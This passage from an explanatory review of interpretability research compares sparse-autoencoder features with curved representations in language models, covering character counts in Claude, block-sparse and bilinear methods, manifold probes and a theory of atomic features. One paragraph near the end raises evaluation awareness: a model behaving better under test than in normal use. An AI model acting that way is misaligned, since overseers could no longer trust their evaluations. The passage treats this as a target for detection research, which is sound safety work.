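Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. If thousands of atoms covered one curve, many of them would point in almost the same direction. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, few atoms did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 atoms whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. But in the one dictionary they examined more closely, all of these neighbours were dead, meaning never active in 250 million tokens. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

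Gurnee and colleagues have more direct evidence about one curve, the one for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its features cover very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. If larger dictionaries kept dividing the curve more finely, the ranges would have become narrower.

Some features did split. Three covered the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly when the end of the line was close. The extra features therefore separated cases by line width instead of dividing the character count more finely. This suggests that the character-count features in Claude don't split endlessly, but features for other curves still might.

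### The atoms vary more than the space they span

The stability of the count features is unusual. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on less data with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set-up for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the atoms closely matched an atom in the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens of training, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. The smaller training sets were still nearly sufficient for good reconstruction.

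Curves may partly explain why atoms differ between SAEs. If we cut a circle into arcs, rotating all the cuts together gives an equally good division, and the circle still lies in the same plane. We would therefore expect different SAEs to learn different atoms that span the same space. Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gerasimov and colleagues, that the features that change between training runs cluster in small subspaces that do recur.

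Bhalla and colleagues found something similar when they compared different SAEs trained on Llama. The atoms matched poorly in direction and in activity on random text, but their activity matched closely on one concept's activations.

The count features may be so stable because the start of the line anchors them, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. Unlike a circle, the character count has a fixed beginning, so shifting all the cuts along the curve would leave a gap or an overhang at the start.

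### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If an SAE has already split a curve, one can try to group the atoms that represent it. Engels and colleagues clustered atoms that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms are active together, using a model that physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons.

In this Ising model, $s_i$ is $+1$ if atom $i$ is active and $-1$ if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is

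$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how much atoms $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, when the other atoms are held fixed. Suppose atoms for cold weather and skiing are often active together, but only because both tend to be active with an atom for snow. Their correlation would be high, but their coupling would be close to zero.

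The sign of the couplings depends on how the SAE represents the shape. Under capture, the atoms are active together, so the couplings are mostly positive. Under shattering, the couplings are strongly negative, because an activation that represents Monday doesn't also represent Tuesday. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two atoms belong together. Dilution produces a mixture of signs, which makes the groups harder to find.

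The procedure has four steps.

1. Record which atoms are active on a large number of tokens.
2. Fit the Ising model to these records.
3. Find groups of atoms with strong couplings, ignoring the signs.
4. Keep the groups whose activity varies mainly along a few principal components.

On the 48 synthetic shapes, this recovered groups that matched the true shapes, even when the SAE had not captured those shapes. For Llama, the researchers compared five similarity measures on the three most informative atoms for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperatures. The Ising couplings separated the concepts cleanly, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Cosine similarity between the atoms' directions and correlation between their strengths both failed to separate the concepts.

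Cosine similarity can fail because atoms that capture a shape can be at right angles to one another, like coordinate axes, and atoms that tile a circle can point in nearly opposite directions. If the atoms for Monday and Thursday pointed exactly at those days on an ideal circle, their cosine similarity would be −0.90.

But the comparison involved only nine atoms, and the choice of atoms may have biased it against cosine similarity. The three atoms that explain most of a shape probably lie far apart on it. Clustering a full dictionary can connect distant atoms through the ones between them, and Engels and colleagues found the weekdays and months in two models this way.

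Bhalla and colleagues then applied their procedure to a dictionary with 32,768 atoms for Llama. The procedure recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a curve they had not looked for, which represents uncertainty in scientific text, such as the amount of measurement error or imprecision. They report no intervention on this curve, so it is unclear whether Llama uses it.

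They describe this kind of grouping as a workaround. Some atoms belong to several concepts, which blurs the couplings, and the groups can only be as good as the SAE's tiling. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they had little success using couplings and other correlations on SAEs for image models. Goodfire also doubts that grouping atoms afterwards is the most efficient approach.

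### Dictionaries of blocks

The alternative is to look for shapes from the start. Several methods do this, but not all of them have been tried on text.

| Method | What it looks for | Labels needed | Tested on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizer | Flat subspaces of a fixed size | No | No, only on image models |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic functions of the activation | No | Yes |
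| Manifold Probe | A smooth curve or sheet for one concept | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | The best of several proposed shapes | Yes | Yes |

A block-sparse featurizer, which *Structuring Sparsity* introduces, is the closest to an SAE. It sorts its directions into blocks of a fixed size $b$, often three. For each activation, it computes $b$ coordinates in every block, keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinates have the greatest overall length, and sets the others to zero. The reconstruction is

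$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g\ \text{kept}} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ its coordinates. Within an active block, all the coordinates can take any value, positive or negative. One block can therefore hold a whole circle. The length of $z_g$ gives the strength of the concept, and its direction gives the position on the circle. Splitting the circle between blocks would bring no gain in sparsity, because the method limits only the number of active blocks.

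*Structuring Sparsity* compares the two kinds of dictionary by how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Suppose an SAE has 30,000 atoms and 60 are active. Specifying which 60 takes about 620 bits. If the same 30,000 directions form 10,000 blocks of three and 20 blocks are active, specifying the blocks takes about 205 bits. Both descriptions also need the values of 60 coordinates.

On synthetic data made by adding shapes together, blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of each shape's variance, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53 per cent. On the image model DINOv3, dictionaries of blocks needed fewer bits than SAEs at every size and level of sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions were the most efficient. Even blocks with 16 dimensions used about three on average.

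In the image classifier InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curved edges at every orientation, while individual neurons and SAE atoms each respond to only a narrow range. The block therefore captures the whole curve of orientations, which is otherwise split across many neurons or atoms.

Jerpelea and Ananthram, who were not on that team, got weaker results on their own synthetic test. It had 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, with four active at a time.

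| Method | Variance recovered, independent features | Variance recovered, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 36% | 36% |
| SAE, atoms grouped afterwards (best method) | 65% | 59% |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 77% | 77% |

The blocks did better than atoms grouped afterwards, especially when some features tended to occur together. But the method often split a shape across two blocks that covered different dimensions of it, and changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this. Each shape did end up in a single block in at least one of ten training runs.

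Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced them with a rule that allows only the stronger of two blocks to be active when both cover similar directions. A block that is repeatedly the stronger one eventually takes over the feature. This rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent. Mixing blocks of different sizes did not work. In one version, the large blocks took over most of the straight features, and in another, one-dimensional blocks were active too often.

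MFA, one of the related methods proposed for language models, also uses subspaces of several dimensions but assumes that each activation comes from just one of them. That assumption doesn't fit a token that represents both a weekday and a position in a line. When Bhalla and colleagues trained MFA on Llama-3.1-8B, it explained only about 55 per cent of the variance. On the synthetic data in *Structuring Sparsity*, MFA recovered 38 per cent of each shape. A version modified to add the subspaces together recovered 88 per cent.

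### Quadratic features

Dooms and Gauderis introduced another approach in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). An SAE computes the strength of each atom from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A bilinear autoencoder uses squares of weighted sums:

$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2$$

For example, suppose that $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two axes of the weekday circle and that both weights $\lambda_j$ are 1. For a day at angle $\theta$, the quadratic feature's strength is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. This one feature is therefore equally strong for all seven days, while a single SAE atom can't be active all the way round the circle. Projecting the activation onto $v_1$ and $v_2$ shows which day it is.

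The directions $v_j$ are eigenvectors of the feature's weight matrix, so researchers can find the relevant subspace from the weights without running the model. If they use PCA instead, the result depends on which activations they choose. In language models, the 2025 paper found curved surfaces and separate clusters, but most of the concepts it examined looked linear.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, tested the method more thoroughly on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. They compared features that use one squared sum, features that combine a limited number of them, and features that can combine any number. Features that combine a limited number reconstructed the activations better than features that use only one in every layer tested, and features with no limit did better still. This suggests that many features need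 more than one dimension.

In layer 18, five dimensions accounted for most of what a typical limited feature responded to, but the unlimited features used many more. The low dimension is therefore partly a result of the imposed limit, and it doesn't establish how many dimensions the features need.

Some of the features Dooms and colleagues describe have a recognizable layout. One places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates uses of "in" before a time from uses before a place. As with SAEs, individual features varied a good deal between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Single features agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent, while the overall subspace agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet intervened on these features, so there is no evidence that Qwen uses the shapes.

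### Starting from a known concept

If we already know which concept we are looking for, we can use its values as labels. An ordinary linear probe would try to predict, say, the year itself from the activation. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which functions of the year are easy to predict. For activations $x_i$ with known values $z_i$, it chooses a function $f$ and weights $w$ and $b$ together to minimize

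$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot x_i - b\big)^2$$

plus penalties on large weights and on functions that bend sharply. The function must have a variance of one, because otherwise the method could set everything to zero and have no error. Once it has found the best function, it looks for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

In the second stage, regression finds the direction $u_k$ in activation space that goes with each function $f_k$. Together, they give the curve:

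$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$$

This method needs only a few functions to cover the whole range of values, whereas linear field probing needs a probe direction for each value. In Llama 2 7B, some of these functions were easier to predict than the year itself. After a rotation that concentrated each function on as few years as possible, the functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

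The method also works for sheets. Modell applied it to the names of 17,381 places in the United States, labelled with their latitude and longitude, and recovered a curved sheet. Although the labels contained only coordinates, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states, which a probe for latitude and longitude alone would have missed.

Modell's steering test on release dates provides some causal evidence for the curve of years. There is no such evidence for any shape that block-sparse featurizers or bilinear autoencoders have found in a language model. However, Modell's method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates probably aren't, since a song from 1977 is more likely to be disco than one from 2015. The recovered curve may therefore include directions for genre as well as for time.

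Supervised multidimensional scaling (Tiblias and colleagues) requires the researcher to propose a shape as well as supply the labels. The shape determines how far apart any two values should be. For instance, Sunday and Monday are neighbours on a circle but the furthest apart on a line that runs from Monday to Sunday. The method then fits a linear projection of the activations so that the distances match the proposed ones as closely as possible. The researcher repeats this for each proposed shape and keeps the one that fits best.

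This comparison is useful when there are clear alternatives, but it can only rank the shapes researchers propose. If the candidates include a flat circle but no rippled loop, the circle may rank first for the months even though their curve extends into more than two dimensions.

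## Does a curve explain a computation better than the separate features it replaces?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, either ten dictionary features or one curve can describe the same character count. The features reconstruct the curve closely, so reconstruction error doesn't show which explanation is better. Researchers disagree about how to choose between them, and some doubt that either description reveals much about the algorithm.

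### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues, who traced the line-breaking mechanism, think the features and the curve are both true descriptions of the same object, an idea they call feature-manifold duality. We can describe the model's estimate of the count by listing which features are active and how strongly, or by giving a position on the curve. They expect most geometric structures in models to allow both kinds of description.

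The operations on the count also have two descriptions. A boundary head compares the character count with the line width. Let $f_a$ be the strength of count feature $a$ and $d_a$ its direction, and let $g_b$ and $e_b$ be the strength and direction of width feature $b$. Leaving out everything else in the activations, the head's attention score before the softmax is

$$\text{score} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\, M_{ab}, \qquad M_{ab} = d_a^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, e_b$$

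Each $M_{ab}$ is the interaction between one count feature and one width feature. With ten features of each kind, one head has 100 interactions, and three heads have 300. On the curve, each head performs one operation, a rotation that moves every count forward by the same number of characters. The rotation also explains why $M_{ab}$ is large when the range of width feature $b$ lies slightly beyond the range of count feature $a$, whether the line is short or long.

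This is the best argument for curves, although the saving is smaller than 100 to 1 because one must also describe the curve. Gurnee and colleagues built their curve from 150 average activations, but sines and cosines would give a shorter, approximate formula. Still, a single description of the curve serves for every boundary head.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity that comes from relying on features alone a "complexity tax". They think an account based on features can be correct but needlessly complicated when the model has a simpler structure. They still consider any true and understandable account of a computation a real achievement, especially if an automated method can produce it. Using curves is one way to simplify the account, and Gurnee and colleagues also suggest looking for hierarchies of features and large-scale patterns in the weights.

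The researchers replaced only some features with curves. They used features alone to explain the steps that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum".

### Geometry as the basic unit

Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) gives curves a larger role. It presents a research programme that aims to understand and control models through the shapes of their representations. In the opening article, Goodfire calls these shapes the "data structures" of neural networks. Goodfire thinks it would be hard to work out how a network computes without knowing these shapes, just as it would be hard to work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing how it stores them.

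One of Goodfire's examples is a set of words that rhyme, or nearly rhyme, with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end of the shape, "car" is further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. Goodfire lists 23 SAE features that reconstruct this shape. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and legal terms such as "Petitioner". A reader probably wouldn't guess from these labels that the features have rhyme in common.

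Some of the difficulty may arise because an automated method labels each feature separately. Labelling groups of features might reveal the rhyme without requiring us to treat the shape as the basic unit.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun make Goodfire's position testable by treating every dictionary method as a hypothesis about how a model structures its representations. If concepts usually have several dimensions, a dictionary of subspaces should give a shorter description of the activations than a dictionary of lines. It did for the image model DINOv3, but images show a three-dimensional world, so a few dimensions per concept may suit images better than they suit text. They don't expect dictionaries of subspaces to be the right choice for every kind of model.

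Goodfire also concedes in its account of SAEs and curves that finding shapes is "only half the battle", and that the other half is learning how the model's operations turn those shapes into behaviour.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best recent defence of single directions in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation from at most $K$ directions from a fixed dictionary of $M$. They prove that this dictionary is unique in the sense that no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly while using fewer than $K$ directions at a time. They also prove that a dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions must use at least $2K$ for some texts.

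They explain the result by comparing dictionaries of directions to vocabularies. Suppose a language had a single word for a tree beside a pavement. The word would be efficient when both were present, but describing a tree on its own would take a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" avoid this problem.

One objection is that SAEs of different sizes often learn different features. Peng and colleagues reply that a small SAE should find the most common atomic features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

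1. Many features in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE.
2. SAEs trained on different texts should share many features.
3. A large enough SAE should contain both broad features and the specific ones that fall under them.

They tested these predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms, trained on representations from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 atoms had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, while principal components from the same texts shared at most 15 per cent.

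One test of the third prediction used words beginning with "a". A small SAE had one feature for all of these words. Medium-sized SAEs replaced it with separate features for "ab", "ap", "as" and so on. In the largest SAEs, the broad feature returned alongside the specific ones. The split also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many atoms at a time as the largest. Some of the splitting that makes dictionaries hard to interpret may therefore come from allowing too few active atoms.

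Peng and colleagues argue that curves are compatible with their theory. They picked 12 features related to months and recorded their strengths on the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31". They then ran PCA on the 12 strengths, ignoring the features' directions. This was enough to recover the curved arrangement of the dates, and eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. They chose the features and filtered the colours after exploring the data, so the result shows that a few features can reproduce a curve but doesn't establish that they usually do.

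Gurnee and colleagues would expect the same result, because under duality the features and the curve contain the same information. The uniqueness proof can't distinguish the two views for a curve like the character count, because one of its assumptions fails there. The proof assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. No token is both 10 and 140 characters into its line, so features for those two counts never occur together. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer Claude's ten count features to another ten that divide the curve at different points.

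Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also needs testing on the activations inside a language model. An embedding describes a whole text, which can easily mention both January and July, while a residual stream describes one position in it. Because Peng and colleagues did not test the effects of changing any features, their results don't show which units a model computes with.

### Doubts about both descriptions

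In their study of calendar sums, Feucht and colleagues ask whether structure in representations implies structure in computation. They found that it does not for the calendar circle in Llama-3.1-8B, because the model adds month numbers in base 10. The evidence that weekdays are seven separate states raises a similar doubt, because the points between them may have no role in the model.

A shape can be relevant to a model's behaviour and still not show what caused it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model whose pattern of errors could be explained either by its representations collapsing into fewer dimensions or by the whole shape shifting. SAEs also allow several explanations. A geometric measurement is useful for prediction only if it can distinguish between the possible explanations.

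Hosseini and colleagues doubt that there is a basic unit. After comparing how Gemma's representations change in several kinds of task, they think that a model has a library of strategies, each with its own geometric signs, and that no single notion of structure covers them all. They also note that geometric properties are hard to test causally, because changing one can push activations to values the model would never produce.

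A purely geometric account also treats the individual entries of an activation as arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this assumption on 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They matched each entry in one model to the entry in another that responded most similarly to a set of sentences, then measured the correlation between matched entries on new sentences. When they randomly rotated one model's activations and repeated the matching, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25.

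The drop is small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models. When the researchers matched the models to recordings from the brain's language areas, average correlations also fell, by 17 per cent in one experiment and 27 per cent in another. But the best rotation they found matched better than the original entries, so the entries aren't the ideal units either. De Varda and colleagues conclude that a theory must explain both the geometry of the whole population and the tuning of its individual units. Their result does not directly support SAE features, which can point in any direction.

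### Four tests of a better explanation

Comparing these positions requires standards that don't favour one of them from the start. Four are useful here.

1. **Fewer parts.** The explanation should predict the model's behaviour as accurately as its rivals with fewer components.
2. **Causal sufficiency.** Changing only the components it names should change the output in the expected way.
3. **New predictions.** It should lead researchers to something they had not already observed.
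4. **Reach.** It should apply beyond the case for which they developed it.

The second test is important, but it often can't distinguish a curve from the separate features that cover it. Claude's ten count features span nearly the same six dimensions as the curve, so a successful swap in those dimensions supports both descriptions.

For line breaking, the curve passes the first test with its rotations. It also led Gurnee and colleagues to a new prediction, which proved correct. After finding one boundary head, they predicted that there had to be others, because a single head can't produce a more curved output than its input allows. The causal evidence is good in Claude, and there is now some in Llama-3.1-8B. When Todd and colleagues removed the three main dimensions of Llama's character-count curve, its line breaks became much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions made little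 or no difference.

The evidence that this kind of explanation applies more widely comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with an exact number of words, ending in a given word. Three attention heads in one layer read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached. Like Claude's boundary heads, each of the three was most active at a different distance from the end.

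They then gave the model pairs of random strings of equal length, so that it had to infer how long a third string should be. The model stored the length at the mark that closed each string. When they replaced the activations at those marks with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model usually ended the third string at about the shorter length. In the three heads, target lengths lie on one curve and current positions on a similar one, and each position aligns best with the length equal to it. The representations of length in a sentence, a random string and a DNA sequence also matched one another, apart from a constant conversion rate.

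Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for other places where these heads are active and found that the model also uses them to predict where a tweet quoted in a news article will end and to lay out tables made of text characters. Two of the three authors had worked on the Claude study, so this is not an independent replication. But the model, its developer and most of the tasks are different, so the alignment of two curves is unlikely to be specific to line breaking in Claude.

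For calendar sums, the calendar circle does not explain the addition. The number circles explain it fairly well, because grouping the adder's neurons by period works for months, weekdays and hours. In a training experiment by Todd and colleagues, correcting only the number circles improved month sums about as much as training on the correct months did. Both versions trained on sums up to 24, but the test included sums up to 96. The evidence for how far this explanation generalizes comes from one model.

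The evidence for these curves is weakest on causal sufficiency. Copying the trained model's improved number circles into the original Llama helped no more than copying a random set of dimensions. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

Line breaking gave a similar result. Training Llama on the shape of the count brought the activations much closer to an ideal helix, raising the $R^2$ from 0.69 to 0.93. Training on the newlines raised it only to 0.73, but that version broke lines more accurately. Evidently, training can improve the computation more by targeting the output than by making the curve cleaner.

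The strongest evidence from new predictions comes from belief states, because researchers calculated the fractals before looking for them in the networks. In some artificial processes, replacing a belief also changes the output as expected. The main weakness is how widely the findings apply, since the evidence from ordinary text is still preliminary. Comparing belief states with separate features is less revealing because a simplex is flat. With two kinds of weather, a 74 per cent belief in rain is 0.74 of the rain corner's direction plus 0.26 of the other's, so two ordinary features whose strengths add up to one can describe it exactly.

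New predictions from Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features also came true, but they concern which features SAEs will find, not how a model will answer a question. They are stronger evidence that the features are stable than that the features play a role in a computation.

### Features as a route to the curve

The best argument for features comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who also introduced the complexity tax. They made little progress with probes and patching alone, and they say they probably couldn't have reached a clear account of line breaking without the features.

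The first clue to the boundary heads was a pair of features that an attribution method identified as the most important inputs to the comparison. One indicated that the current line had 35 to 50 characters, and the other that the previous line had 40 to 60. The researchers also saw that several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that the features covered different parts of a curve.

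The researchers found dozens of features that seemed to concern newlines, but they couldn't tell them apart by reading examples of text that activated them. The differences became clear only when they measured each feature on text wrapped at known widths. They could do this because they knew how to vary the text's character count and line width.

This history shows that features are valuable for discovery, even if the curve explains the computation more simply afterwards. A method that found curves directly could weaken this argument, but the researchers describe their work as "an existence proof more than a general recipe".

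### Concepts with no known parameter

A character count is unusually convenient to study because researchers know its value at every token, can change it by editing the text, and can average the activations for each value. They can't do this for a concept like sarcasm, which has no agreed scale. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as the main limit of the geometric approach, which also takes a lot of researchers' time.

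Evaluation awareness, a model's belief about whether it is being tested, is a practical example. It matters for safety because a model might behave better under test than in normal use. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026) suggests that steering along a curve of beliefs might help researchers detect and change this belief. To draw such a curve in the usual way, researchers would need texts ordered by how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They can label a prompt as a test or a normal request, but that label doesn't show what the model believes.

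A single feature is easier to use in such a case. Researchers can examine the texts that activate it, give it a provisional name and change its strength without first placing the texts on a scale. The feature may cover only part of the concept, as the individual features for rhyme do, but it gives them something to test.

Methods that need no labels might find the whole shape. Goodfire's rhyme example and its curve of scientific uncertainty in Llama both came from such methods, but people still had to work out what each shape represented. Todd and colleagues see the same obstacle to training models on geometry more widely, because before correcting a shape, researchers need to find one that the model uses, identify the variable it represents and decide what its ideal form would be.

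### Larger models

The most detailed accounts of models using curves describe Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. How well these accounts apply to the largest current models is uncertain. Outside researchers can study Google's embedding model because customers receive its embeddings, but they can't patch the internal activations of closed chat models. Only the developers and people they give access to can run the most informative tests on those models.

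It is also hard to predict what such tests would find. A larger model has more dimensions, and in the small networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, the circle disappeared once every feature could have its own direction. But Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the line-breaking curves are so clear because Claude is good at the task. If so, more capable models might have clearer curves for more tasks. The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct show that a model with 70 billion parameters can still use curves.
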